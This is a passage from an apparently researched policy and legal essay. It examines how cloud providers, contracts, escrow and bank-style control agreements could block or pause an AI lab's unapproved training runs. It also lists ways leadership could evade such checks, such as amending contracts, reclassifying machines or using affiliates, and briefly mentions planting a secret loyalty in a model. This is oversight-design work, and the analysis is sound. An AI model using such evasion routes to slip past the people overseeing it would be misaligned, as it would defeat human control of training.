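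The provider needs a request that it can refuse, but it receives none when a lab has reserved whole machines, as OpenAI can. One solution is to keep the machines in small groups and connect them into a large cluster only for an approved job. Ansari thinks such limits on cluster size are achievable in the near term. The lab would lose some flexibility, and it would have to agree to the arrangement when it signs the contract.

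### The unapproved run at the gate

Under such a contract, the provider receives a request for 2,048 chips for up to 24 hours for the chief executive's run. The provider's software multiplies the two numbers to get 49,152 chip-hours. Because it counts the hours requested rather than the hours used, it detects the breach before the run starts.

The software then checks for an approval and finds none, so it automatically refuses the request. It sends the account and the committee the same short message, saying that the request exceeds 10,000 chip-hours and has no valid approval. Nobody at the provider has to doubt the chief executive's honesty or read a letter from a stranger. The refusal doesn't breach the contract, because the lab agreed to the condition.

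Finally, the provider records the time, the account, the chips and hours requested, the rule it applied and the result. The record contains none of the lab's code or data, so the committee can read it without learning technical secrets. If somebody had only misfiled the approval, the lab could attach it and start within minutes.

If the chief executive asks instead for 2,048 chips for four hours, the request comes to 8,192 chip-hours and needs no approval. The provider must then end the job after four hours, since it allowed the job on that basis.

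### Cloud features that bind an administrator

Some cloud services already let a customer restrict what its own administrators can do. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how to prevent stored files from being deleted until a set date. Under the strict setting, called compliance mode, even the root user, who has full control of the account, can't delete a locked file or shorten the lock period. A contract could require the lab to lock a training run's data and saved models this way before the provider releases the chips. The provider could check the lock without reading the files.

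AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes a feature that makes certain operations wait until enough members of a team agree. A request expires after 24 hours, and not responding counts as a rejection. A team has three to 20 members, at least two of whom must approve. Once the team is active, an administrator can't change its membership or voting threshold without the team's consent.

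This is very close to what a training policy needs, but it doesn't yet cover training. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists operations on backups and payment keys, but not starting a computing job. The backup function could still help preserve evidence, because an approval team can open protected copies from a separate account even when the main account is inaccessible.

| AWS feature | What it prevents | Who can still undo it |
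|---|---|---|
| Retention lock, compliance mode | Any user deleting the file before the date | Whoever can close the entire AWS account |
| Retention lock, governance mode | Most users deleting the file | Users with a special permission |
| Legal hold | Deletion, with no end date | Any user with permission to place or remove holds |
| Multi-party approval | One person carrying out a protected operation | The approval team, by its own vote |

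A chief executive may be able to order a step as drastic as closing an account, so the overseer or another independent body should own the account that holds the locked records.

Administrators who managed a customer's logins could also reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's place in the approval feature. AWS (2026) responded in February 2026 by emailing approvers a one-time code. The code goes to the address registered in the customer's own identity system, so an overseer should ask who controls that system.

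### Conditions that are too wide or too narrow

A condition that covers too much will stop ordinary work. Anthropic rented about 325,000 chips from SpaceX, which would together pass a threshold of 10,000 chip-hours in under two minutes just by answering customers. The threshold should therefore apply only to machines that the lab sets aside for training, with detection methods to check that the others do no training. If the threshold is very low, the committee will have to sign hundreds of approvals a week and will stop reading them. If an approval covers only one exact version of the code, the lab would have to return to the committee after every small repair.

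A threshold of 10,000 chip-hours may miss the most dangerous runs, because altering an existing model usually takes far less computing than training a new one. An executive might be able to plant a secret loyalty with a run well below the threshold, and lowering it far enough to catch that run would overwhelm the committee. A better second condition would cover any job, whatever its size, that alters one of the lab's most important models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends that two people authorise sensitive operations on such models, and suggests splitting the cryptographic key so that neither person holds all of it. If the lab encrypted the stored model and the committee held part of the key, nobody could retrain that copy without the committee.

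The same standard warns that two-person rules can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. A large run should therefore need two signatures to start but only one to pause. A lab may also need to retrain a model urgently to fix a dangerous fault, so some approvers must be reachable at night. Approvers leave or stop answering, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show who still responds.

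Providers and overseers will also disagree about how sensitive a detector should be. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to tolerate more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, and a provider to tolerate more missed runs in order to flag fewer legitimate customers. The contract can reduce this conflict by attaching different consequences to different evidence. A missing signature is a plain fact and can justify an automatic refusal, while a detector's alarm should only require the provider to notify the overseer and ask the lab for an explanation.

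## Giving an outsider rights under the lab's cloud contract

A condition that a provider can check, such as a signed approval, is only as strong as the contract that contains it. If the lab's leadership asks the provider to ignore the condition and the provider agrees, somebody else must be able to object. The contract could make the overseer a third-party beneficiary, who can enforce the provider's promise without having signed the contract.

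Courts traditionally let only the people who made a contract enforce it. The best-known American departure from that rule is *Lawrence v. Fox*, an 1859 decision of New York's highest court, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Part VI. Third Parties*. Holly, who owed money to Lawrence, lent money to Fox for a day, and Fox promised to repay it to Lawrence. Fox didn't pay, and when Lawrence sued, Fox objected that he had made no promise to Lawrence. Lawrence won because Fox had taken the money in return for a promise to pay Lawrence.

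Judge Comstock dissented, reasoning that Holly could withdraw his direction to pay Lawrence at any time, and that Fox's promise to follow it would then end. Judge Gray, writing for the majority, doubted this but did not need to decide it. A lab that tells its provider to obey an overseer is in Holly's position, and the lab's ability to withdraw that direction is the main weakness of an outsider's right.

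### Who counts as a beneficiary

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from incidental ones, who merely happen to benefit. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has quoted the test in section 302, which has two requirements. First, recognising the outsider's right must be appropriate to carry out the parties' intention. Second, either the performance must pay off a money debt to the outsider, or the circumstances must show that the person receiving the promise intends the outsider to benefit from it. The parties can agree that an outsider has no such right.

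An overseer would normally have to rely on the intended benefit, which is slightly awkward because it gains little from a halted training run, while the people the run might have endangered gain much more. If a provider promised only to "support the lab's safety policies", it could argue that the overseer's benefit was incidental. That argument would be harder to make if the provider had promised to act on the overseer's own instructions.

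New York courts, which would interpret CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, require clear evidence that the parties intended to give an outsider rights. In *Dormitory Auth. of the State of N.Y. v Samson Constr. Co*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2018) recognised two situations in which an outsider may enforce a contract: when nobody else could recover for the breach, or when the contract's language otherwise makes clear that the parties meant to allow it.

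In that case, a state agency had hired an architect, Perkins, and a contractor, Samson, for a forensic laboratory that New York City would use. Poor support for the excavation caused a neighbouring building to sink by up to eight inches, and the project ran more than 18 months late and cost an extra $37 million. The city sued Perkins under the agency's contract and lost. Everyone knew the laboratory was for the city, and the contract even made Perkins responsible for some of the city's extra costs. But the agency could itself sue Perkins, and the Perkins contract, unlike Samson's, had no term that named the city as an intended beneficiary or let it enforce the contract.

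The court generally requires express language in construction contracts, where many firms' agreements overlap. It might be less strict with a cloud contract, but an overseer shouldn't count on that. In 2025, the New York case *Malan v QPS 23-10 Dev., LLC* repeated DiFiore's two-part test.

The main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI would fail that test because, under section 13(g), the agreement benefits the two companies, their successors and anyone to whom they validly transfer it. The overseer also would not be the only one able to recover, because OpenAI could sue CoreWeave for ignoring an agreed stop, even if OpenAI's chief executive would never allow the suit.

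### Disclaimers and borrowed duties

An overseer is worse off under a contract with a standard clause denying rights to third parties than under one that doesn't mention third-party rights. Judge Parker (2005), in *India.com, Inc. v. Dalal*, applied New York law to a claim by Sandeep Dalal, who had helped to arrange the sale of an internet company. The sale contract named Dalal as the broker and referred to the fees he was due. Another clause, headed "No Third Party Beneficiaries", denied any right or remedy to everyone except the parties, their successors and certain people they had agreed to indemnify. The trial court ultimately awarded Dalal $931,364, but the appeals court ruled that he was not a beneficiary of the contract, because a clause of this kind is decisive under New York law.

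*Second Circuit Provides Cautionary Tale For Contractual Provisions Negating Third Party Enforcement* (Broughel, 2012) describes disclaimers of third-party rights as common in commercial agreements. Courts sometimes let outsiders sue anyway. New York Appellate Digest's *Plaintiff, as a Third Party Beneficiary of the Agreement, Had Standing* (2018) reports one such decision, in which the exclusion was boilerplate. Mondaq's *When Do Private Equity Funds Have Standing to Assert Indemnification Claims* warns that a disclaimer may not bar a suit if other terms plausibly give outsiders enforceable rights. An overseer with only hours to stop a run would not have time to litigate whether the disclaimer applies.

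The easy fix is to write an exception for the overseer into the disclaimer, as the parties in Dalal's case did for the people they indemnified. The lab and the provider can also add the exception later. In *Benipal v. Herath* (1998), a dispute over a contract that had excluded outsiders, a New York appeals court held that a material modification replaces the terms it affects.

Even a contract made to benefit an outsider may give that outsider no right to enforce it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed standard agreements with the federal health department, promising not to charge certain hospitals and clinics, most of them serving poor people, more than a ceiling price. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these clinics, sued nine companies for overcharging. The agreements repeated duties from a federal statute, and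 the county conceded that the statute gave clinics no right to sue. The Court held that a suit on the contract was in substance a suit on the statute, and rejected the argument that clinics could sue as beneficiaries of the contract. It left open whether an agency could expressly authorise such suits in a contract.

The same could happen to an overseer if a future law required labs to keep a training policy but let only a regulator enforce it. If the lab and the cloud provider promised only to "comply with the law", their contract might give the overseer no rights of its own, so it needs a separate promise. The contract should also let the overseer see the provider's usage records, because in *Astra* the law stopped the health department from revealing companies' prices, and the Court took this as a sign that Congress had not meant the clinics to sue over them.

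The courts in *Astra* also disagreed about whether outsiders make good enforcers. The Ninth Circuit, whose ruling the Supreme Court reversed, thought that suits by clinics would ease the burden on a government that was doing the job badly. Government inspectors had estimated that clinics overpaid by $3.9 million in one month. The Supreme Court feared that potentially thousands of clinics would bring uncoordinated suits and get conflicting rulings.

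Both arguments apply to AI labs' safety commitments. Outsiders can act when a board or regulator fails to, but a lab that any member of the public could sue would have a strong incentive to promise less. Giving the right to one named overseer avoids most of the confusion that worried the Supreme Court, but enforcement then depends on that overseer acting.

A statute can also give an outsider rights that a contract omits or limits. In June 2026, New York's highest court considered a claim by technicians who tested fire alarms in public buildings. New York law requires public works contracts to include a promise to pay workers the prevailing local wage. Some of their employer's contracts omitted the promise, and all of them barred suits after one year. Judge Singas (2026), writing for a unanimous court in *Walton v Comfort Systems USA (Syracuse), Inc*, held that the law inserts the promise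 into every such contract and that the one-year limit does not bind the workers. Singas noted that an outsider's rights ordinarily can be no greater than those of the parties. Unless a legislature requires an overseer's clause in cloud contracts, the overseer has only the rights that the lab and provider choose to give it.

Under English law, outsiders generally could not enforce a contract until the UK Parliament passed the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. Under section 1, an outsider may enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. It may also enforce a term that purports to benefit it, unless the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. An overseer with an express right therefore need not prove that it gains anything from a halted run. The contract must identify the overseer by name, class or description, but the overseer need not exist yet, so the right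 can cover a foundation that the lab has not yet set up. The Act does not extend to a company's constitution, so a UK lab could not give an overseer a right under the Act to enforce its training policy by writing the policy into its articles.

### Taking the promise back

Suppose OpenAI and CoreWeave add an overseer's right to their contract, and a year later OpenAI's chief executive wants to start the unapproved run. The simplest way would be to ask CoreWeave to delete the right first. CoreWeave would have to agree, but it has little reason to refuse a large customer. The published text sets no special procedure for amendments. A new order form would also work, since it prevails over the rest of the contract. Such contracts do get amended. A financing document on Boardroom Alpha's website mentions an "Amendment #1" to another CoreWeave–OpenAI master agreement, dated March 2025.

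Section 311 of the *Restatement*, the majority view in American courts, lets the original parties change or cancel the promise until certain things happen. A few states follow an older rule that makes the outsider's right permanent at once. Section 2 of the UK Act is similar to section 311 but differs in ways that matter to an overseer.

| What happens | Effect under section 311 | Effect under the UK Act |
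|---|---|---|
| The contract makes the right irrevocable, or requires the overseer's consent to changes | The parties can't change it alone | The parties can't change it alone |
| The overseer accepts the promise | Ends the parties' power, if the lab or provider had asked it to accept | Ends the parties' power once the provider receives the acceptance |
| The overseer relies on the promise | Ends the parties' power, if the reliance is justified and the overseer materially changes its position | Ends the parties' power, if the provider knows of the reliance or should have foreseen it |
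| The overseer sues on the promise | Ends the parties' power | Not a separate ground |

Under section 311, the overseer's acceptance, reliance or lawsuit counts only if it comes before the overseer has notice of the change. If a chief executive deletes the right and emails the overseer five minutes later, the deletion stands if the overseer had done none of these things before the email.

From the day it is signed, the contract can require the overseer's written consent to any change. As a second protection, the lab and the provider should both ask the overseer in writing to accept the promise. The overseer should accept that day, get a receipt from the provider, and keep a record of what it does in reliance on the promise, such as hiring engineers to answer calls at night.

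The overseer can do none of this unless it knows about the right. Under a confidential contract like OpenAI's, both companies would have to agree to let the overseer have a copy. The overseer must also be easy to find, because a UK court can dispense with its consent if nobody can reasonably trace it, so an institution with a permanent address is a better choice than a named individual.

A ban on amendments still leaves gaps. According to the Lord Chancellor's Department's explanatory notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, the Act does not affect changes that the contract already lets one side make alone, such as when a builder's customer alters the details of the work. Suppose a cloud contract gives the overseer a right over "training machines" but lets the lab decide which machines those are. The chief executive could remove 2,048 chips from that category and start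 the run on them without amending the contract.

The lab could also let the contract expire or have a sister company sign a new one. OpenAI may transfer its whole agreement with CoreWeave to an affiliate without CoreWeave's consent, and any clause giving an overseer rights would transfer with it. But a new contract between CoreWeave and the affiliate would include that clause only if they added it. An overseer that signs an agreement with the provider itself is in a stronger position, because amending a contract normally requires the consent of everyone who signed it.

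### Defences and remedies

Because the overseer's right comes from the lab's contract, defects in that contract affect the overseer too. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries* explains that if the provider could defend itself against the lab by proving fraud, mistake or illegality, it can use the same defence against the overseer. If the lab tricked the provider into signing, an innocent overseer might therefore lose its right. The UK Act also gives the provider defences based on the overseer's own conduct, such as misleading the provider.

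A chief executive might try to exploit this by having the lab break the contract, so that the provider could treat its own promises as suspended. Refusing to pay would work poorly, because the provider could then turn off the machines and end the run. A dispute over security or confidentiality might work better.

Under the UK Act, the parties can agree to remove such defences. The Lord Chancellor's Department gives the example of a collector who already owes a dealer money and buys a painting for somebody else. The collector and dealer can agree that the dealer may not withhold the painting because of the old debts. Similarly, a provider can promise not to refuse to carry out a stop because of a dispute with the lab.

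A right to damages would be of little use to the overseer, because damages compensate claimants for their own losses and a foundation loses no money when a lab trains a forbidden model. A provider that expected to pay only a token sum might well prefer to breach the contract and keep its customer happy. The contract could fix a payment for each breach, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely loss.

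The overseer therefore needs an injunction, a court order that makes the provider stop the job or preserve the evidence. The UK Act expressly gives outsiders the same access to injunctions as the parties. With an injunction, a provider on OpenAI's terms also need not fear breaching the contract, because those terms let CoreWeave suspend service when an injunction expressly requires it.

An injunction may still come too late. A judge asked for an emergency order will usually consider whether the overseer is likely to win and whether delay would cause harm that money can't repair. A clear clause helps with the first question. But if the committee chair learns of a 24-hour training run in its third hour, the lawyers file their papers by the tenth, and a judge signs the order at the end of the twentieth, the order would prevent only the last four hours of training. An injunction is more useful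 as a threat, since a provider that knows it would lose in court has less reason to ignore the overseer.

### The EU's standard clauses

Cloud companies already sign contracts that outsiders can enforce. In 2021, the European Commission issued standard contractual clauses for companies that send personal data out of the EU. Clause 3 lets the people whose data is sent enforce most of the other clauses against both the sender and the recipient, although they haven't signed the contract. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all use the clauses in their cloud terms. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta each list a data-protection exhibit, the usual place for such clauses. If OpenAI's exhibit includes them, its contract with CoreWeave already gives some outsiders rights they can enforce.

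If the companies removed these rights by deleting Clause 3, they could no longer rely on the standard clauses to make their data transfers lawful, so they have an interest in keeping it. They may add terms but may not alter or contradict the standard ones, which prevail over any conflicting agreement, even a later one. They must also choose a governing law that recognises third-party beneficiaries. As with the fire-alarm technicians' wages, the protection comes from legislation, so a lab and its provider can't reproduce it by themselves.

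The best-known litigation over standard clauses relied on data-protection law rather than a beneficiary's contract claim. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to the Irish data-protection regulator about Facebook's data transfers under an earlier version of the clauses. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, mainly on the regulator's duties and the validity of the EU's legal arrangements. In January 2025, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man in Germany because the European Commission had caused his IP address to go to Meta without safeguards such as standard clauses. His claim also rested on data-protection law.

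People who can complain to a regulator or sue under a statute have little need for a contract claim. The EU clauses are therefore good evidence that large cloud companies will accept outsiders' rights when the law gives them a strong reason to, but weaker evidence that outsiders will use those rights.

### A model clause

The clause below has five terms. It assumes that a foundation holds the right and that the safety committee's chair may send stop instructions on the foundation's behalf.

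> The foundation is an intended third-party beneficiary of this clause. It may give the provider the instructions described here and may enforce them in court in its own name, whatever the rest of the contract provides.

When the chair's letter arrives in the third hour of the unapproved run, the provider can find the foundation's name in its own contract. The wording follows the city's term in Samson's contract, which was missing from Perkins's. It also keeps a general disclaimer from defeating the foundation's claim the way one defeated Dalal's. The provider should also hold a list of the people who may sign for the foundation and have a secure way to check their signatures, so that a forged email can't stop a run.

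> If the foundation names a job and states that the job lacks the required approval, the provider will refuse or pause it within 15 minutes and preserve its records and stored data for 30 days. The provider does not have to check whether the foundation is right. Complying with the foundation's request is not a breach of contract, and the lab will keep paying for the machines.

If the chair writes exactly three hours into the run, the provider must pause the run before it has used more than 6,656 of its 49,152 chip-hours, without waiting for the provider's own figures to show a breach. The duty to preserve data would have to override terms such as CoreWeave's zero retention policy, and the provider would need a technical way to block deletion from the lab's account.

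> From the day they sign, the lab and the provider may not change, cancel or replace this clause without the foundation's written consent. This clause prevails over every order form, including later ones. The lab and the provider will include it in any other contract under which the provider supplies computing to the lab or its affiliates.

This term helps if the chief executive prepares for the run by signing a new order form for 2,048 chips that bars the provider from suspending them for any reason. The foundation can argue that the new wording does not affect its right, and the provider can't claim to be surprised. If the provider signs a separate contract with an affiliate and leaves the term out, it breaks its promise to include it. The foundation still has no claim against a different provider that never agreed to the term, so the lab needs the same term in each of its cloud contracts.

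> The provider may not refuse a stop because of anything the lab has done or failed to do, or because anyone at the lab tells it to ignore the foundation.

The provider would still have to pause the job if, ten minutes after the chair's letter, the chief executive told it that the lab was disputing its last bill and that the chair was acting out of spite. But no wording is likely to remove every defence. A court would not make a provider break the law, and the provider would not have to follow a forged instruction, because it would not have come from the foundation.

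> If the provider does not obey, the foundation may ask a court for an immediate order. The lab and the provider agree that money would not repair the harm and that the foundation does not have to prove a financial loss.

If the provider ignores the letter, the foundation may have to seek a court order. A judge would not have to accept the companies' statement about harm, but the statement would weaken any claim by the provider that damages were enough. The foundation should have its court papers drafted in advance. It should also have money available, because New York courts normally require anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to post security, which covers the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. If the judge signs the order only after the training run has finished, it can still require the provider to preserve the training data and the saved copies of the model.

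## Three-party agreements and escrow

A third-party beneficiary has to enforce a contract that others signed and may be able to change. If the overseer signs an agreement with the lab and the provider, they need the overseer's consent to change it. Lenders routinely sign similar agreements with borrowers and their banks, and an overseer could copy much of the design.

### The bank control agreement

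A company that borrows money may pledge its bank balance, so that the lender can take the cash if the company doesn't repay. The pledge alone gives the lender little protection, because the bank takes instructions from its customer, the company, which could empty the account before the lender got to court. An overseer of an AI lab has the same problem, because the cloud provider takes instructions from the lab.

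The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that the American states have enacted with some differences, solves the lender's problem through what it calls control. Under New York's version of section 9-104, according to the New York State Senate's *Control of Deposit Account*, a lender has control of a bank account if it is the bank, becomes the bank's customer for that account, or has its name on the account. It also has control if the lender, the borrower and the bank have agreed that the bank will follow the lender's instructions about the money "without further consent by the debtor" (the borrower). The *Initial Report of the Joint Task Force on DACA* (deposit account control agreements) explains that a lender needs this three-party agreement when it isn't the bank and can't conveniently become the bank's customer. An overseer is in a similar position, since becoming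 the provider's customer would make it liable for the lab's bills.

The borrower consents once, when it signs the agreement with the lender and the bank. If the borrower later defaults, the lender sends the bank a notice, and the bank stops taking the borrower's orders and follows the lender's. The bank doesn't ask for the borrower's consent again, and it must follow the lender's orders even if the borrower protests. Once the borrower has repaid the debt, the lender has to give up control.

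New York's statute, as FindLaw's *Control of Deposit Account* reproduces it, allows conditions in such an agreement "other than further consent by the debtor". For example, a bank may require the lender to certify a default before the bank acts. An overseer's agreement could likewise require a signed statement that a run lacks approval, but should never require the lab to confirm that statement.

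### Blocked from the start or on notice

Under a blocked agreement, the borrower can't withdraw money unless the lender releases it. Under a springing agreement, the borrower uses the account normally until the lender sends its notice. A springing agreement still gives the lender control because, under the Iowa Legislature's *Control of deposit account*, a lender has control "even if the debtor retains the right" to direct the funds.

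An AI lab would probably need both kinds of agreement. The approval requirement for large runs resembles a blocked account, since the provider releases the chips only when the safety committee signs. For smaller jobs, a springing right would let the lab's engineers work freely until the overseer sent a stop instruction. A springing agreement usually includes a template for the lender's notice, according to the law firm Lewis Rice's *“Control” Your Destiny*. A similar template would suit a cloud provider, because its night staff could check the committee chair's message against it.

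Banks commonly allow themselves one or two business days to act on a notice, and sometimes longer, and payments already in progress may still go through. Even one business day would be too long for the unapproved run. An overseer has a good argument for a limit in minutes, because a wrongly paused job is easier to reverse than a wrongly sent payment. The provider can restart the job if the lab has been saving copies of the model during the run.

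The bank's other protections would suit a provider with little change. The bank may normally rely on a notice that appears genuine, and it has no duty to investigate whether the borrower defaulted. The borrower agrees to cover the bank's losses from obeying the lender, and sometimes the lender shares this obligation. The bank is usually liable only for serious fault, such as gross negligence. It can also leave the arrangement by giving notice, often about 30 days. An overseer should ask for a longer notice period and a promise that the provider will stop supplying training machines when it leaves. Nobody can force a provider to sign, and the Code likewise lets a bank refuse a control agreement even when its customer asks for one.

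Lenders also guard against a borrower that moves its money. Lewis Rice advises them to have the bank promise not to change the account's name or number without the lender's written consent, and to have both the bank and the borrower promise to warn the lender before closing the account. An equivalent agreement for a lab would bar the provider from moving machines out of the training category, or into a different account, without telling the overseer. Lenders cover the borrower's other accounts too. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for a loan of up to $3.1 billion, requires springing control agreements over every bank and securities account of the borrower and the subsidiaries that guarantee its debt. A lab could promise the overseer that it will train only with providers that have signed the same agreement, so that training anywhere else would immediately put it in breach.

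### Letters of credit

A firm can obey an outsider without judging a dispute, as a bank does under a letter of credit. An importer's bank promises a foreign exporter that it will pay when the exporter presents certain documents, such as a shipping receipt and an invoice. The bank checks only whether the documents match the letter's terms. If the importer complains that the goods are poor, the bank still pays, and the importer has to sue the exporter. In a standby letter of credit, the required document may be just a signed statement that the other party has defaulted.

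Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a letter of credit is irrevocable unless its terms say otherwise, so the bank can't cancel or amend it without the consent of the person it has promised to pay. There is an exception for fraud. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corp.*, a New York case from 1941, the buyer alleged that the seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish and drawn up documents describing them as bristles. The court held that it could stop the bank from paying if this was true. Courts are much less willing to intervene when the parties honestly disagree about the quality of the goods.

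A stop instruction could work the same way. The provider would check that the notice names the account and the job, states that no approval exists, and has a valid signature. If so, the provider would pause the job, and the lab would take any complaint to the overseer.

A standby letter of credit could remove a provider's financial reason to refuse an overseer's request to pause a run. Suppose the provider pauses an unapproved run at the end of the third hour, and the machines stand idle for the remaining 21 hours. At SpaceX's June prices, that would cost about $227,000. If the lab had bought a standby letter for that amount in advance, the provider could claim the money from a bank by stating that it had paused machines at the overseer's request and that the lab had refused to pay for them. The promise to pause would not itself be a letter of credit, since those cover payment or the delivery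 of something valuable, and banks have up to seven business days to examine the documents.

### Software escrow

In escrow, a neutral party holds something and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A company that depends on a small developer's software may worry that the developer will go out of business. The developer can deposit its source code, the human-readable form of the program, with an escrow agent, and all three sign an agreement. The agreement usually requires the agent to release the code to the company if the developer goes bankrupt, stops trading or fails to maintain the software.

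When the customer asks for the code to be released, the agent forwards the request to the developer, which commonly has ten business days to object. If the developer objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides. The agent stays neutral by not deciding who is right, but this delays the release. Ten business days is two weeks, long enough for 14 consecutive runs like the chief executive's.

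Source code is less useful when the software runs as a service in the developer's cloud account. In cloud versions of escrow, the agent holds administrator login details for that account or keeps a second copy of the whole system. If the agent releases what it holds, the customer can keep the service running. The login details stop working if the developer changes them, so the agent has to test them regularly. An overseer that relied on login details would have the same problem if a chief executive could order them changed.

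### What an agent could hold for a lab

**Authority to approve large runs.** An agent could hold a cryptographic key that the provider requires before releasing more than a set number of chips. After receiving the committee's signed approval, the agent would use the key for that job only. If the agent did nothing, the run would stay blocked. The agent could instead hold the committee's part of the key to an encrypted model. Unlike a contract with a provider, this would also prevent the model from being used on another company's machines, because a copy would still be encrypted. It works only as long as the leadership has no access to a decrypted copy.

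The lab's board could sign a standing order to pause a training job, leave the job and date blank, and deposit it with the escrow agent. When the overseer certifies that a run has no approval, the agent fills in the blanks and sends the order to the provider. Lenders already use similar documents. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan agreement requires the owners of the borrowing company and its subsidiaries to hand over any share certificates with signed transfer forms that leave the date and recipient blank, so that the lenders' agent can fill them in later. A pre-signed order would carry the lab's authority as the customer, so it might fall under the clause in OpenAI's contract that allows suspension at the customer's request. But a customer can normally cancel an order before anyone carries it out, so the provider must have already promised the overseer to ignore a cancellation.

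**Records.** The agent could receive usage logs, fingerprints of the training data, and encrypted copies of the data and saved models. Releasing these would let the overseer, or an examiner both sides trust, find out what the training run was for. Disclosure can't be undone, and waiting doesn't destroy evidence the agent already holds, so the lab could reasonably have ten business days to object before a release. It should have no time to object before a stop takes effect.

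An escrow agent's caution does the least harm when inaction keeps a run blocked or evidence safe, and the most with the standing stop instruction, where inaction lets the run continue. Sending stop instructions directly to the provider is faster, and the agent adds little unless the provider refuses to deal with the overseer.

### Whether the lab can take the power back

If a lab only authorises an overseer to give orders in its name, it can usually withdraw that authority, even if the document calls it irrevocable. The lab would be liable for breaking its promise, but the withdrawal would still take effect. Lenders can hold authority that the borrower cannot withdraw, because it protects an interest of their own.

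The leading American case is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships if he failed to repay. Rousmanier died still owing money. Chief Justice Marshall held that the power died with him, because Hunt had only a power to sell and no interest in the ships. If Rousmanier had transferred an interest in the ships to Hunt as security, Hunt could still have sold them.

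The modern rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is more generous. A power can be irrevocable if its purpose is to secure the performance of a separate duty, and it may be held for someone else's benefit. A lab could therefore promise a foundation, in a separate contract, that it will follow the training policy, and give the foundation a power to stop jobs as security for that promise. Courts have mostly applied the rule to debts and property, so a judge might not extend it to a safety policy.

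A three-party agreement protects the overseer more simply, because the provider makes its promise directly to the overseer. The lab can't cancel that promise by withdrawing authority, just as a borrower can't release its bank from a promise to the lender. In ordinary times, an overseer with the provider's signature can resist a chief executive without holding a property interest.

A property interest gives more protection than a contract against people who signed nothing. A lender's security interest can bind a buyer of the property and rank ahead of later creditors. It also generally survives the borrower's bankruptcy, although the court will normally delay its enforcement. An overseer with only a contract has claims against the companies that signed it. If the lab goes bankrupt, it might be able to abandon the agreement and leave the overseer with only a claim for damages, which would be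 worth little.

The agreement should also be consistent with the companies' other contracts. OpenAI's 2025 contract with CoreWeave has a clause superseding all earlier and simultaneous agreements between them about OpenAI's use of the service. The clause wouldn't cover an overseer's agreement signed afterwards. If the companies later adopted a new master contract with the same clause, they couldn't remove the overseer's rights without the overseer's consent, but an express statement that the three-party agreement continues would prevent a dispute about this.

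### A security interest in the lab's cloud contract

A lab might try to give the overseer a lender's kind of interest. The Uniform Commercial Code defines a security interest as an interest in property that secures "payment or performance of an obligation", so the obligation need not be a debt. Rights under a contract count as property. This suggests an arrangement with four steps:

1. The lab promises a foundation that it will keep the training policy, and the foundation promises in return to monitor it.
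2. The lab grants the foundation a security interest in its rights under the cloud contract, including its right to ask for a suspension.
3. The foundation files a public notice of its interest, normally in the state where the lab is incorporated.
4. If the lab starts a run without approval, it is in default, and the foundation may use the lab's right to ask the provider to pause the machines.

This construction is untested. The definition supports it, but lenders designed their practice around debts, and several problems arise when the obligation is to follow a training policy.

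The cloud contract may forbid the lab to transfer its rights. Section 3(c) of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does so, except where the contract expressly permits a transfer. Section 13(g) lets OpenAI assign the agreement with CoreWeave's consent, which CoreWeave may not unreasonably withhold, but it covers the whole agreement, not a single right to ask for a pause. Section 9-408 of the Code overrides many bans on transfer, but only to let the security interest exist. It doesn't oblige the provider to recognise the foundation or follow its instructions. The foundation would still need CoreWeave's signature, and if CoreWeave were willing to sign, they could make a three-party agreement with OpenAI instead.

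A lender's remedies are also poorly suited to enforcing a training policy. When a borrower defaults, the lender usually sells the property to recover its money. If a foundation sold a lab's computing contract over one missing approval, the damage would be far out of proportion, so the agreement should limit the foundation to pausing jobs and preserving records. But if the foundation can never sell the property or draw money from it, the lab's other creditors could argue that the foundation has no real security interest. Those creditors may also have made the lab promise not to pledge its assets to anyone else. Finally, a training policy has no natural end comparable to repaying a debt, so the lab would want a fixed term or some way out.

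An overseer should therefore get the three-party agreement first. The security interest might be worth adding for protection in a bankruptcy or sale, but the overseer should not rely on it to stop a training run.

A pledge of cash would be legally more certain, because the law and the forms for it already exist. The lab could put money for the overseer's legal costs into a blocked bank account and sign an ordinary control agreement over it. The lab's leadership then couldn't stop a lawsuit by refusing to pay for it.

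### What CoreWeave's lenders obtained

Lenders already hold rights over some contracts between AI labs and cloud providers, because CoreWeave borrows against its customers' promises to pay. In July 2025, a group of banks agreed to lend $2.6 billion to fund CoreWeave's computing services for OpenAI. According to CoreWeave, the loan matures in August 2030, and its security includes substantially all the assets of a CoreWeave subsidiary. In March 2026, CoreWeave completed an $8.5 billion loan backed by computing hardware and a customer contract, which Latham & Watkins (2026) described as the first of its kind with an investment-grade credit rating.

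The most useful evidence for an overseer is CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026), which revised the $2.6 billion loan. The loan depends on OpenAI's other contract with CoreWeave, from March 2025. CoreWeave had assigned the relevant part of that contract to another subsidiary, which is also a borrower. The borrowers cannot change a material term of a "Material Project Contract" in a way that is material and adverse to the lenders. Changes that are material to the lenders but not adverse need the consent of the lead banks, Morgan Stanley and MUFG, which cannot unreasonably withhold it. The OpenAI contract is very likely a Material Project Contract, because it brings in the money to repay the loan.

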